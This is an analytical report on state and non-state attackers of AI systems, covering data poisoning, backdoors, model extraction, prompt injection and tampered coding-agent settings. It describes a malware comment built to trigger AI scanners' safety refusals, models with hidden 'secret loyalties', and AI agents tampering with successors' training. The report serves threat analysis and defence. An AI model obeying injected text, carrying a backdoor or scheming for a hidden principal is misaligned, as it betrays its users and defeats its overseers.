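# State and Non-State Attackers of Widely Used AI Systems: Who They Are and What They Gain

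## Attackers, targets and kinds of attack

An attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate attempt to steal the system, corrupt it, deceive it, use it without permission or disable it. The target may be the model, the part that has learned from data to write text, recognise images or operate software. It may also be something the model depends on, such as a customer's login or the building that houses the computers. The known and accused attackers include intelligence services, criminal gangs, commercial rivals and individuals working alone.

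Attacking AI differs from using AI to attack something else. Google's threat researchers described an example of each in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that they found a system called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix, uses AI models to look for the flaw, writes a program to exploit it and runs it, with no person involved. AI is the tool here, and the apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

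The researchers also described a case in which AI was the target. A suspected North Korean group broke into cryptocurrency companies and altered settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. After that, starting the assistant also triggered the download of a hidden remote-access program.

One operation can both attack AI and use it as a tool. The same North Korean group used AI-generated photographs for the fake recruiters who lured its victims, and a thief who steals access to an AI service may use it in further attacks. This report covers attacks on AI, meaning incidents in which an AI system, or something it depends on, is the target of the theft, tampering, deception or damage. Most threat reporting is about AI as a tool. Of the seven areas of harm in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), six concern what people did with the company's models,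 and only one, the unauthorised copying of the models' abilities, is an attack on AI.

### Who the attackers are

A "threat actor" is any person, group, company or state that carries out or intends an attack. A state-sponsored actor is one that a government runs, pays or directs. A state-aligned actor serves a government's interests, but nobody has proved that the government directs it. Non-state actors include criminal gangs seeking money, companies that want a competitor's technology, insiders who misuse the access their employer gave them, and activists with a political cause. Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involve suspected state groups, criminals, sellers of commercial spyware, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

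The line between state and non-state actors is often hard to draw. Microsoft (2026) describes a group it calls Sapphire Sleet as a North Korean state actor, yet the group mainly steals cryptocurrency to raise revenue, as one would expect of a criminal gang. Private firms can also work for states. Google's researchers found a contractor building a platform to run more than 100,000 online accounts for influence campaigns, and Help Net Security reports that the contractor planned to sell the platform to its own government and to foreign clients. Such a firm is a non-state actor while it writes the software, but becomes state-sponsored once a government pays for a campaign. Someone who sees only the fake accounts may be unable to tell when that happened.

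### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) divides an attacker's possible targets into five layers: data, software, storage, computing hardware and network. Dividing them slightly differently, into six parts, makes it easier to match each part with the attacks on it.

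| Part | Kind of attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: the examples a model learns from | Data poisoning | Plants material in the data to change the model's behaviour, sometimes to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
| Weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Theft or tampering | Copies or alters the files that hold the numbers |
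| | Model extraction | Trains another model on the first model's outputs without permission (with permission, the process is called distillation) |
| Inputs: whatever the model reads or sees in use | Evasion | Changes an input so that the model misreads it |
| | Prompt injection | Places text where the system will read it and take it for an instruction |
| Surrounding software: code libraries, connectors, add-ons, settings | Supply-chain compromise | Tampers with a component that many users install on trust |
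| Accounts that give access | Credential theft | Steals a password, key or token and uses the service as its owner would |
| Buildings and chips | Physical attack | Damages a data centre or cuts off its power or connections |
| | Hijacking of computing power | Runs programs on the victim's machines |

Some of these attacks need no inside knowledge. Foundjem and colleagues distinguish "white-box" attackers, who know a model's design and can reach the model or its training data, from "black-box" attackers, who can only send queries and look at the answers. An ordinary user account gives black-box access, which is enough for evasion, extraction and inference attacks. In evasion, the attacker adjusts a query little by little until the model gets it wrong. In extraction, the attacker collects answers and trains a substitute model on them. In inference, the attacker sends many queries to work out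 whether particular data was used in training, which may expose private information. For poisoning, the attacker needs a way to get false examples into the data before training, and the effect appears only when somebody uses the finished model.

In practice, attackers have so far favoured the software around the model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the most capable models as still "highly resilient to direct compromise" and reports that attackers were instead targeting the programs that connect models to other systems. One of these was LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a company reach several providers' models. A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised it in March. Google sells such models, so it has an interest in calling them resilient, but the incidents it lists do fit its claim that attackers were targeting the connecting software.

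Attackers can exploit many parts of the software around a model. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, on a user's behalf. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) list project files, agent instructions, runtime settings and extension packages as things that can influence what a coding agent trusts and executes. The altered Claude Code settings are one example. Settings files can also help thieves get into accounts. SecurityBrief reports that some password-stealing malware now looks for coding assistants' configuration files, which may hold access keys in plain text.

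Some attackers target AI models directly. *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese ITmedia article on Google's September 2026 threat report, describes attackers who stole pharmaceutical research, AI research data and a healthcare organisation's own AI model, then demanded a ransom from the organisation. It also describes an extraction campaign that sent more than 100 million prompts to one of Google's models. In a third case, a prompt injection, TeamPCP's malware contained a comment full of extreme text, apparently meant to trigger the safety functions of AI security scanners and stop them from analysing the code.

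Hijacking computing power is a borderline case, because the machines' owner may not be using them for AI. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes intruders who installed and ran a freely downloadable model in their victims' cloud systems, where the companies that monitor commercial AI services could not see it.

Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 distinct threats. Of these, 26 came from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI; 12 from the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm; and 55, more than half, from peer-reviewed papers. The count covers documented kinds of threat, so it doesn't show how often attackers use each one.

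### Attribution and the names of groups

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack. Investigators usually start by grouping separate intrusions into a cluster because they share servers, malware, methods or types of victim. They then try to connect the cluster to particular people, an organisation or a government, using evidence such as language, the operators' mistakes and information that intelligence agencies are willing to share.

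Microsoft's attribution of the tampering with Mastra, a set of software packages for building AI agents, is fairly typical. Two days after the poisoned packages appeared in June 2026, the company attributed them with "high confidence" to the group Sapphire Sleet. Microsoft said that the servers and methods matched the group's earlier operations, and that the attackers had installed a remote-access program the group had used before.

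Any single clue to an attacker's identity is weak. One of exploit_agent's configuration files contains comments in Russian, which suggests that their author knows the language but is hardly evidence of who employs them. Groups can also deliberately imitate one another. An attacker's skill used to be a useful clue, because only a well-funded team could run a complicated campaign against many victims at once, but Anthropic's investigators no longer consider it reliable. In their cases, an activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator all sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

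The phrase "high confidence" comes from government intelligence work. In American usage it means that a judgement rests on good information, often from several sources. It does not stand for a percentage, and the judgement can still be wrong. Companies have no common standard for the phrase, so their reasons and exact claims matter more than the label. In its May report, for example, Google had high confidence that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a flaw in a system administration tool. It based this judgement on the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. The judgement concerns how the attackers worked and would not help identify them.

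One group can have half a dozen names, because each security company uses its own data to cluster activity and its own scheme to name the clusters. CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion* compares the main schemes. Microsoft uses weather (Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia), while the security company CrowdStrike uses animals (Panda for China, Bear for Russia). Google labels clusters at an early stage of investigation "UNC", for "uncategorized", followed by a number. Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gives established groups a two-word name whose second word shows the country or type, such as Neptune for North Korea.

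Microsoft's Sapphire Sleet thus overlaps with CrowdStrike's Stardust Chollima and Google's UNC1069. Google, which renamed UNC1069 Midnight Neptune in July 2026, suspects the group of altering the Claude Code settings. The Mastra and Claude Code cases may therefore involve the same people, although the different group names make this hard to see.

Microsoft's Sapphire Sleet overlaps with Google's Midnight Neptune, but Google cautions that no two organisations have the same view of the threat landscape, so exact comparisons between their groups are rarely possible. Microsoft and CrowdStrike began working together in June 2025 to translate between their naming schemes, and CrowdStrike reported that they had sorted out the names of more than 80 groups. Even so, Microsoft's findings about Sapphire Sleet may not apply to everything Google tracks as Midnight Neptune.

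### Capability, intent and the limits of the evidence

An attacker's capability is what it can do to an AI system, given its skills, tools, money and access. Its intent is what it is trying to achieve.

A completed attack is the best evidence of capability, followed by working tools on an attacker's own server. Boasts and published attack code are much weaker evidence. Help Net Security reports that after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work. A laboratory demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but not that any known threat actor could carry it out. A successful attack on an AI system does not always take special knowledge of AI. For example, changing a settings file on a computer that one has already broken into is ordinary hacking. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to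 mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed weaknesses, only faster and on a larger scale.

Intent is harder to establish. The evidence comes from whom attackers choose, what they take, what their programs search for, and any orders, contracts or statements that become known. The malware in the Mastra packages checked browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, which suggests that the attackers wanted money and that AI developers were a convenient way to get it. eSecurity Planet reports that the group that ran its own model in its victims' clouds has also targeted proprietary AI research, so that group, unlike the Mastra attackers, shows signs of wanting AI for its own sake.

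Nearly all the public evidence on these questions comes from security vendors, AI companies and governments, all of which have a stake in it. Vendors sell protection against the threats they describe. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings together with a Google security product, and Microsoft's analysis of the Mastra attack lists the Microsoft products that detect it. This is a reason to be wary of the alarm in such reports more than the technical details, which often include server addresses and file names that other specialists can check. Vendors also see only some attacks. Microsoft processes 84 trillion threat signals a day, but these may not include an attack on someone who uses none of its products.

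AI companies can read what attackers typed into their models, but hardly anyone else can, so outsiders have to take much of the companies' account on trust. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical, so they cannot show how common any kind of misuse is. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its most powerful models. That finding reflects well on its safeguards, but it depends on the company's ability to detect misuse.

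Governments have intelligence that companies lack, but they publish little of it and may have diplomatic reasons for naming a rival. Their most useful publications are often practical warnings, such as the FBI's alert of 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, an AI hacking framework that attackers had used against targets including banks, hospitals and government bodies.

News coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. The articles by Help Net Security, Hindustan Times, SecurityBrief, ITmedia and eSecurity Planet all retell findings from Google, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The leading publishers are also mostly American. The sample categories in Google's naming system include China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and criminals, but none for the United States or its allies. If Western agencies attack foreign AI systems, these publishers are unlikely to report it.

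## Which states and groups have reason to attack AI systems

Governments publish some of their thinking about AI in war in military journals, testimony to legislatures and draft laws. These sources show what a state could gain by attacking an opponent's AI and what might hold it back. They are weaker evidence of what the state does, because officers write about many operations that nobody carries out, and officials discuss their rivals' aims more freely than their own.

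### China

China has two reasons to attack foreign AI. It wants to catch up with the United States, which gives it a reason to steal AI technology. It also expects American forces to use AI in battle, so it has reason to learn how to deceive or disable that AI.

Chinese military writers are open about wanting to catch up with the United States. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a Georgetown University centre, reviews 59 articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. The writers saw AI as a unique chance to equal or overtake the United States militarily, and many feared that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was still behind. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024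 to July 2025 and finds that AI is central to the PLA's plan to match or exceed American forces by mid-century.

The 2026 war in Iran seems to have added to the urgency. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports on a commentary in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. The commentary called the American and Israeli campaign the first to use AI throughout, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets and assessing results, and urged the PLA to move faster. A military that believes it is behind has a motive to steal, but it has an equally good motive to spend more on its own research, so these texts make theft plausible but are not evidence of it.

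PLA writers have also set out ways to defeat an opponent's AI, which they call "counter-AI warfare". Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a May 2025 PLA Daily article that divides the enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power and recommends attacking all three at once. Attacks on data include data poisoning, as well as coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another. Attacks on algorithms use evasion, meaning inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak spots. Attacks on computing power range from physical and cyber strikes on data centres to flooding the battlefield with electronic noise to waste the enemy's computing capacity. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists backdoors as a possible method.

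These ideas date back to at least 2021. CNA (2021), an American research organisation, found that Chinese writers stressed the importance of data, algorithms and computing power to China's own future forces. The PLA Daily scheme treats these same things as targets. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2021) described PLA projects that used AI to degrade American military systems, for example by jamming radar adaptively. Textbooks from Chinese defence universities discussed how to counter particular American drone-swarm projects.

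Wang and colleagues caution that journal articles may not reflect what the PLA actually does, but it has practised at least the simpler parts of the scheme. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units, which deceived the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. The deceived side revealed its own positions by firing at the decoys and lost more than half of its fire units. However, decoys are much older than AI, and they fool people too. All the training that Defense One describes concerns battlefield deception, and none of it involves corrupting a commercial model such as a chatbot.

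The Chinese military's growing dependence on AI is one restraint on China, because an attack on American AI could invite a similar attack in return. Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers worry about backdoors in their systems, about fake signals, maps and videos that could deceive them, and about strikes on the computing centres and power plants that support them.

Sutton (2026), a Pentagon official, described China's cyber operations to the House Armed Services Committee as "undeterred". Rudd (2026), the head of US Cyber Command, told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that Chinese operators were trying to embed themselves in American infrastructure to be ready to attack in a crisis. According to Rudd, China insists that it is only defending itself. Both officials were addressing committees that help set their budgets. They were also discussing cyber operations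 in general, so their testimony is stronger evidence of China's willingness to break into computer systems than of any plan to attack AI.

### Russia

Russia's aims abroad give it more reason to influence AI systems than to break them. Rudd told senators that Russian cyber operators work to subvert Ukraine and divide its Western allies. Many people now get news and explanations from chatbots, so a government that could insert its version of events into the answers would reach them through a source they already trust, but only while they keep using the chatbot.

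The war in Ukraine gives both armies a more immediate reason to attack AI systems. Drones and surveillance systems use AI to recognise vehicles and soldiers, so an army that can fool the other side's AI will lose less equipment.

Russia seems to prefer operations it can deny. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, reports in its *2026 State of Security* (2026) that Russian state operators changed their methods in 2025 to favour stealth, deniability and durability. The company expects Russia to put more pressure on Europe while managing the risk of escalation. According to Rudd, the Kremlin also encourages, or at least tolerates, criminals whose attacks on foreign targets happen to serve its interests. Quietly shaping what a chatbot learns would suit this approach better than shutting it down.

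These assessments come from Russia's opponents and concern its operations in general. Russia's motive for attacking AI is therefore an inference from its wider aims, while Chinese officers have written about China's motive themselves.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea needs money that sanctions cannot block. Rudd said its cyber operations focus on evading sanctions and exploiting cryptocurrency for revenue, which supports its nuclear and missile programmes. North Koreans also earn wages under false names. The US Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* says a man received five years in prison for helping to steal Americans' identities and sell them to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies.

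AI companies attract such thieves because they have money and valuable credentials and hire programmers who work remotely. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that North Korea would also have a strong incentive to plant a backdoor in the US government's AI agents if it learned that the government was using them to speed up its administration. Their example is hypothetical, and it fits North Korea's known priorities less well than theft does, because such a backdoor would bring secrets and influence more readily than money. The threat of punishment probably restrains North Korea less than most states, because it is already under heavy sanctions.

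Iran's opponents are richer and better armed, so it needs cheap ways to hurt them, and some of its usual methods have weakened. According to Recorded Future, Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 killed senior commanders and damaged Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces. Of the armed groups that Iran supports in the region, only the Houthis in Yemen responded with force.

The spread of AI gives Iran new targets. If PLA Daily is right about the 2026 campaign, Iran's enemies now use AI to help choose what to bomb, so disrupting that AI would have direct military value. The data centres that run AI are also large, expensive and impossible to move, while a drone costs far less. The main restraint is retaliation. Iran's leaders have already suffered a good deal of it, which may have made them more cautious or persuaded them that caution does not protect them.

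### The United States and its allies

The United States and its allies have the same reasons to attack a rival's AI, although their officials usually discuss the subject as a matter of defence. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of the Chinese military's requests to suppliers, found that the military wanted AI for every domain of warfare, including systems to help commanders with targeting. In a war with China, American forces would gain as much from feeding such systems false data as Chinese forces would from doing the same to American systems.

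The best-known American programmes are defensive. Defense One lists GARD, a Pentagon research project on making models robust against deceptive inputs, and TrojAI, an intelligence-community project on detecting backdoors. It also says that Chinese companies sell tools for testing models as defence, but that users learn from them how to attack an opponent's algorithms. The same must be true of GARD and TrojAI, since testing a defence against backdoors requires making some.

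According to Rudd, US Cyber Command has a five-year AI roadmap, intended partly "to counter AI threats and seize emerging opportunities". Rudd does not specify whether this includes attacks on foreign AI or only protection against hackers who use AI, but does make clear that the United States uses cyber operations to support military force, most recently in Venezuela.

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) more explicitly proposes that the Pentagon set up a unit to monitor the AI of China and other adversaries. Harrigan, a member of the House of Representatives from North Carolina, proposed it in June 2026. The unit would keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes, including their key personnel and suppliers. It would also identify "vulnerabilities in adversary artificial intelligence systems that could be exploited" to maintain America's military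 advantage. A separate classified programme would develop countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations, intelligence collection and command systems. One member's amendment is not government policy, but it shows that American legislators can openly propose exploiting weaknesses in foreign AI.

Similar proposals appear in Taiwan, the likely target of a Chinese attack. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in the Taiwanese navy's journal, 張 warns that Chinese AI systems for planning battles could predict how Taiwan would hide its forces, and urges the navy to develop "counter-intelligentization" techniques to defeat those systems with polluted data and tactical deception. PLA writers recommend much the same methods.

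The United States has reason to be careful about attacking AI systems because it depends on them itself. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, and that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. The US government may therefore not want attacks on AI to become normal. American companies also sell AI around the world, and foreign customers would trust them less if they caught the US government tampering with a model.

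### The accusation over DeepSeek

The best-known accusation against the United States concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. On 28 January DeepSeek said that large-scale malicious attacks had hit its online services, and it temporarily restricted registration by people without a Chinese mobile number. Chinese state media soon pointed to the United States. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, a cybersecurity expert told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that all the attacking IP addresses were American.

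Chinese security companies' own figures do not support such a broad claim. Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) reports that one of these companies, XLab, distinguished two kinds of attack. In the first, attackers tried to guess users' passwords. All the addresses involved were American, but half belonged to virtual private networks, which let a user anywhere in the world appear to be in the United States. In the second, known as distributed denial of service (DDoS), attackers flooded DeepSeek's servers with traffic to overload them. Most of the addresses XLab still saw in these DDoS attacks on 29 January were in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself. *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*, by another Chinese security company, NSFOCUS, traced only 20% of the attack infrastructure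 to the United States, with 17% in Britain and 9% in Australia.

Even an accurate count of addresses would not show who was responsible, because an address identifies a connection rather than the person using it, and attackers routinely work through other people's machines. The BBC could not verify the claim that the attacks came from the United States, according to its report reprinted in Saudi Gazette as *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025). XLab also noted that the attacks on 28 January peaked between 3 and 4 a.m. in Beijing, early afternoon on the American east coast, and took this as a sign that they crossed borders. But the same hour is evening in Europe, so the timing is weak evidence of where the attackers were.

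There is better evidence that the attackers were organised. Between 20 and 26 January, XLab saw mainly floods of traffic that are fairly easy to block. On 27 and 28 January, the attackers switched to traffic that imitated ordinary users, which is harder to filter out. NSFOCUS found that when DeepSeek changed its network address, the attackers quickly adjusted and attacked again. On 30 January, two botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, joined the attack. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) names them as HailBot and RapperBot. XLab said both are often hired out to customers, and concluded that somebody had hired them.

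American prosecutors later charged the alleged operator of one of these services. The US Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering "Rapper Bot" DDoS-for-hire Botnet* (August 2025) accuses a 22-year-old of renting out a botnet whose targets included a US government network. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), which studied the criminal complaint, reports that the botnet had attacked Defense Department internet addresses, and that its most lucrative customers extorted online businesses, including gambling operations based in China. Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reports that the man signed a plea agreement in August 2026 but had not yet entered the plea in court.

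An American probably ran part of the botnet infrastructure used against DeepSeek, but he ran it as a business, and the US government prosecuted him for it. A botnet that attacked the Pentagon would be an odd choice for an American agency, though an agency, a competitor or an extortionist could still have hired it through an intermediary. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention DeepSeek. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the operator admitted to wiping the attack logs about once a week, so there may be no record of who ordered the January 2025 attacks. XLab's experts did not name a culprit. They listed commercial competition, theft of technology and state-backed efforts to hold back Chinese industry as possible motives for attacks on technology companies.

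### Criminals, rivals, insiders and activists

Criminals mostly want money. They can resell stolen access to AI services, demand a ransom for a stolen model, or threaten to knock a service offline. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the investigator in the Rapper Bot case estimated that a 30-second flood might cost a victim between $500 and $10,000, which helps explain why some victims pay. Fear of the police does influence criminals. The botnet's operators limited most customers to 60-second attacks and kept the network to a moderate size to avoid attention. But Recorded Future found that pressure from law enforcement had broken up large criminal groups without eliminating them, leaving a more decentralised and resilient criminal world.

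A commercial rival can gain more from copying a competitor's model than from damaging it, because a good copy saves years of research. The rival might also gain customers when the competitor's service fails. But companies are easier to punish than anonymous hackers because they have assets that a court can seize and a reputation to lose, and the competitor can close their accounts.

Insiders already have access to a company's systems and know how it monitors them, while an outside attacker must work to get both. Banerjee and Aarne describe employees who might act out of ideology or a personal grievance, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited them. They focus particularly on executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. Executives who secretly made a powerful model loyal to themselves could use it to influence public debate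 or government policy. The threat of prison is the main restraint on most insiders, but senior executives have fewer colleagues who can stop them.

Activists who oppose AI may want to make models worse or more expensive to train, and some have tried by poisoning training data. They have little money and rarely have inside access, and an attack that harmed ordinary users could lose them public support. Terrorist groups have fewer scruples but also lack skills. Rudd said the Islamic State and al-Qaeda still intend to target Americans, although their capabilities have eroded. Rudd mentioned the groups' propaganda but did not mention any interest in attacking AI.

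### Are states the likeliest to tamper with models?

Banerjee and Aarne rank these attackers by how likely they are to tamper with a leading AI model. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. Subversion includes political bias, backdoors and "secret loyalties", where a model schemes for the attacker on its own initiative. They think current models are not capable enough for secret loyalties but could be soon.

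| Possible attacker | How likely, according to Banerjee and Aarne | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| States | Most likely | Strategic motive, large resources and a record of similar operations |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Access and knowledge, but severe legal penalties |
| Terrorists | Moderately likely to try, less likely than states to succeed | Limited money and skill, which allow only crude attacks |
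| AI agents with goals their developers did not intend | Probably not yet capable | Could one day tamper with the training of their successors |
| Criminals seeking money | Not a leading candidate | Theft and ransomware pay better |

The ranking is a judgement without probabilities, and it mainly concerns threats to American AI. The case for putting states first depends on their motive, resources and record, and on how much they fear being caught.

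The motive for sabotage, at least, is weaker than the ranking suggests. In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne agree with sceptics that states are unlikely to sabotage AI at its present level, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and AI is not yet instrumental in developing weapons. They think AI could plausibly become central to weapons in the near future, and would expect states to sabotage it then. The PLA's writing on counter-AI warfare and the reported use of AI against Iran suggest that states already have a motive to attack military AI. That does not necessarily give them a motive to attack the commercial models that millions of people use, but the more armed forces and government agencies rely on those models, the more reason states will have to attack them.

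States have skilled teams, spies and knowledge of unfixed software flaws, but the simplest kind of tampering requires none of these. Anyone can put poisoned text on the public internet in the hope that a developer will train on it, and laboratory experiments suggest that a small number of documents may be enough to create a backdoor. States have an advantage in more precise attacks. Much of the data for the later stages of training is private, so an attacker who wanted to design poison to get past the developer's filters would usually need an insider, and intelligence services are good at recruiting insiders.

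Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet and Triton as precedents for state sabotage. Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton was malware aimed at industrial control systems. Researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, so Western states have a record of sabotage too, as do their rivals. These cases show that governments will sabotage a technology if it matters enough to them. Neither case involved an AI model, though, and poisoning a model's public training data is much less predictable, because the attacker cannot be sure that the poisoned data will survive filtering or have the intended effect.

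A state caught tampering with a model could face damaged diplomatic relations, sanctions and retaliation. These matter much less to North Korea than to a country that trades with its victim. An employee who does the same risks prison, which is one reason to expect more tampering from governments than from individuals. Poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model, so a careful attacker might reasonably expect to escape blame.

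States also have a reason not to damage a rival's AI, because they may be using it themselves. Suppose Chinese companies write software with an American model or train their own models on its answers. If Chinese agents made the American model worse, they would harm those companies too, and the companies' own models might inherit the fault. An intelligence service that can read what foreign officials type into a chatbot has a similar reason for restraint, since visible damage would drive the officials away and probably start an investigation.

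This consideration is a strong reason against sabotage, which harms everyone who uses the model. It is a weaker reason not to plant a backdoor that appears only in, say, American government software, because the model would still work normally for everyone else. Even then, the trigger might occur outside the intended target, or another country's hackers might find the flaws and use them first.

A state's interest in keeping a rival's AI working could also disappear in a war. The Chinese operators Rudd describes, who enter infrastructure and prepare to attack in a crisis, would gain little by doing damage in peacetime. With similar access to an AI system, they would have good reason to leave it running until the fighting started.

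## How wide use raises the attacker's gain

An attack on a widely used AI component can pay even if it seldom works and earns little from each victim. Suppose that N systems depend on one component, such as a model, a connector or a code package. An attacker who tampers with the component compromises a share p of those systems and gains a value v from each. The attack costs C to prepare and carry out. There is also a chance q that somebody identifies the attacker, who then suffers a loss L, such as prison or sanctions. The attacker's net gain, G, is:

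G = N × p × v − C − q × L

Setting G to zero gives the number of systems at which the attacker breaks even:

N = (C + qL) / (pv)

In a hypothetical case, an attack costs $200,000 and the expected loss from identification, qL, is $300,000. The attacker compromises 1% of the systems that use the targeted component and earns $500 from each compromised system, which averages $5 across all the systems that use it. The attacker breaks even if 100,000 systems use the component, loses $250,000 if 50,000 do, and makes a net gain of $4.5 million if one million do. For a government that does not fear punishment, qL is zero and the break-even point falls to 40,000 systems. Some components may therefore be too little used to interest a criminal but still worth a state's effort.

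These calculations assume that the attacker's costs stay the same however many systems use the component, which is roughly true of software. The North Korean group that poisoned the Mastra packages paid nothing extra for each additional developer who installed them. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) made a similar point about computer viruses, and called the added risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Popular products attract more attackers, and a virus also spreads faster when most of the computers it reaches run the vulnerable program. Faster spread raises p, so the gain can grow faster than the number of users.

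The value v does not have to be money, and it can differ between victims. An intelligence service may want only the files of one ministry. Wide use still helps the service, because someone in the ministry is more likely to use a popular component than a rare one.

### When everything fails at once

Some attackers care less about the total gain than about making everything fail at once. A government might want this at the start of a war. The outages after Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026 show that many customers can lose a service at the same time.

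If ten government agencies each use a different AI model, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each model, the chance of breaking all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the agencies share one model, the attacker needs to break only that model, so the chance of compromising all ten agencies is 10%.

| Outcome | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| No agency fails | 35% | 90% |
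| At least one agency fails | 65% | 10% |
| All ten agencies fail | One in ten billion | 10% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |

The expected number of failures is the same whether the ten agencies share one model or use separate ones, so an attacker who earns a fixed sum from each agency that fails would have no preference. A spy who needs access to any one agency would prefer separate models. Only an attacker who wants all ten to fail depends on the agencies sharing a model.

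Computer scientists call this kind of shared dependence a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* credits the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest with probably the first use of the word for computers, in 1997. The best-known warning is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which was about Microsoft Windows, then 94% of the comparable consumer software sold in the United States. It argued that spare computers protect against random faults but not against an attack that can reach all of them, because the spares have the same flaws, and that only using different kinds of system helps. A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance published the report, but said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

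Diversity is hard to achieve, however. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using operating systems from ten unrelated vendors would expose only about 10% of its machines to any one flaw, but thought it next to impossible to find more than three.

Users may also have good reasons to converge on one system. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second usually has to take the algorithm's second choice, including any mistakes in the ranking, whereas its own staff would have judged the candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, each firm can do better by choosing the algorithm whatever the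 other does, but both would be better off if neither used it. Their model has no attacker, but it shows how sensible individual choices can lead everyone to the same system, even when the result is worse for all of them.

Choosing different AI models does not guarantee that they will fail independently either, because developers often train one model on another's answers. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models share weaknesses by counting the distinct attacks needed to break every model in a group. The count ranges from one, when a single attack works on all of them, to the size of the group, when every model needs its own. The attacks added strings of text to harmful requests, and a model counted as broken if it gave a harmful answer. The researchers looked for an attack that broke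 as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest.

Breaking a group of eight models from five developers took 5.4 attacks on average. That fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For a more uniform group of six, five of them versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen, the average went from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. In a third group, of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers cut by 15% the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group, but the models' individual resistance fell by only 5.3%, so testing each model separately would have missed most of the change.

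The researchers could see inside the models, which outside users of a commercial service cannot do, so a real attacker might need more attempts. But even a small overlap removes most of the protection in the ten-agency example. If there is a 1% chance that one attack works on all ten models, the chance that all ten fail is at least 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent models.

Having several AI agents check one another's work has the same weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, adds that shared errors can compound over time because the agents keep changing the market they all respond to.

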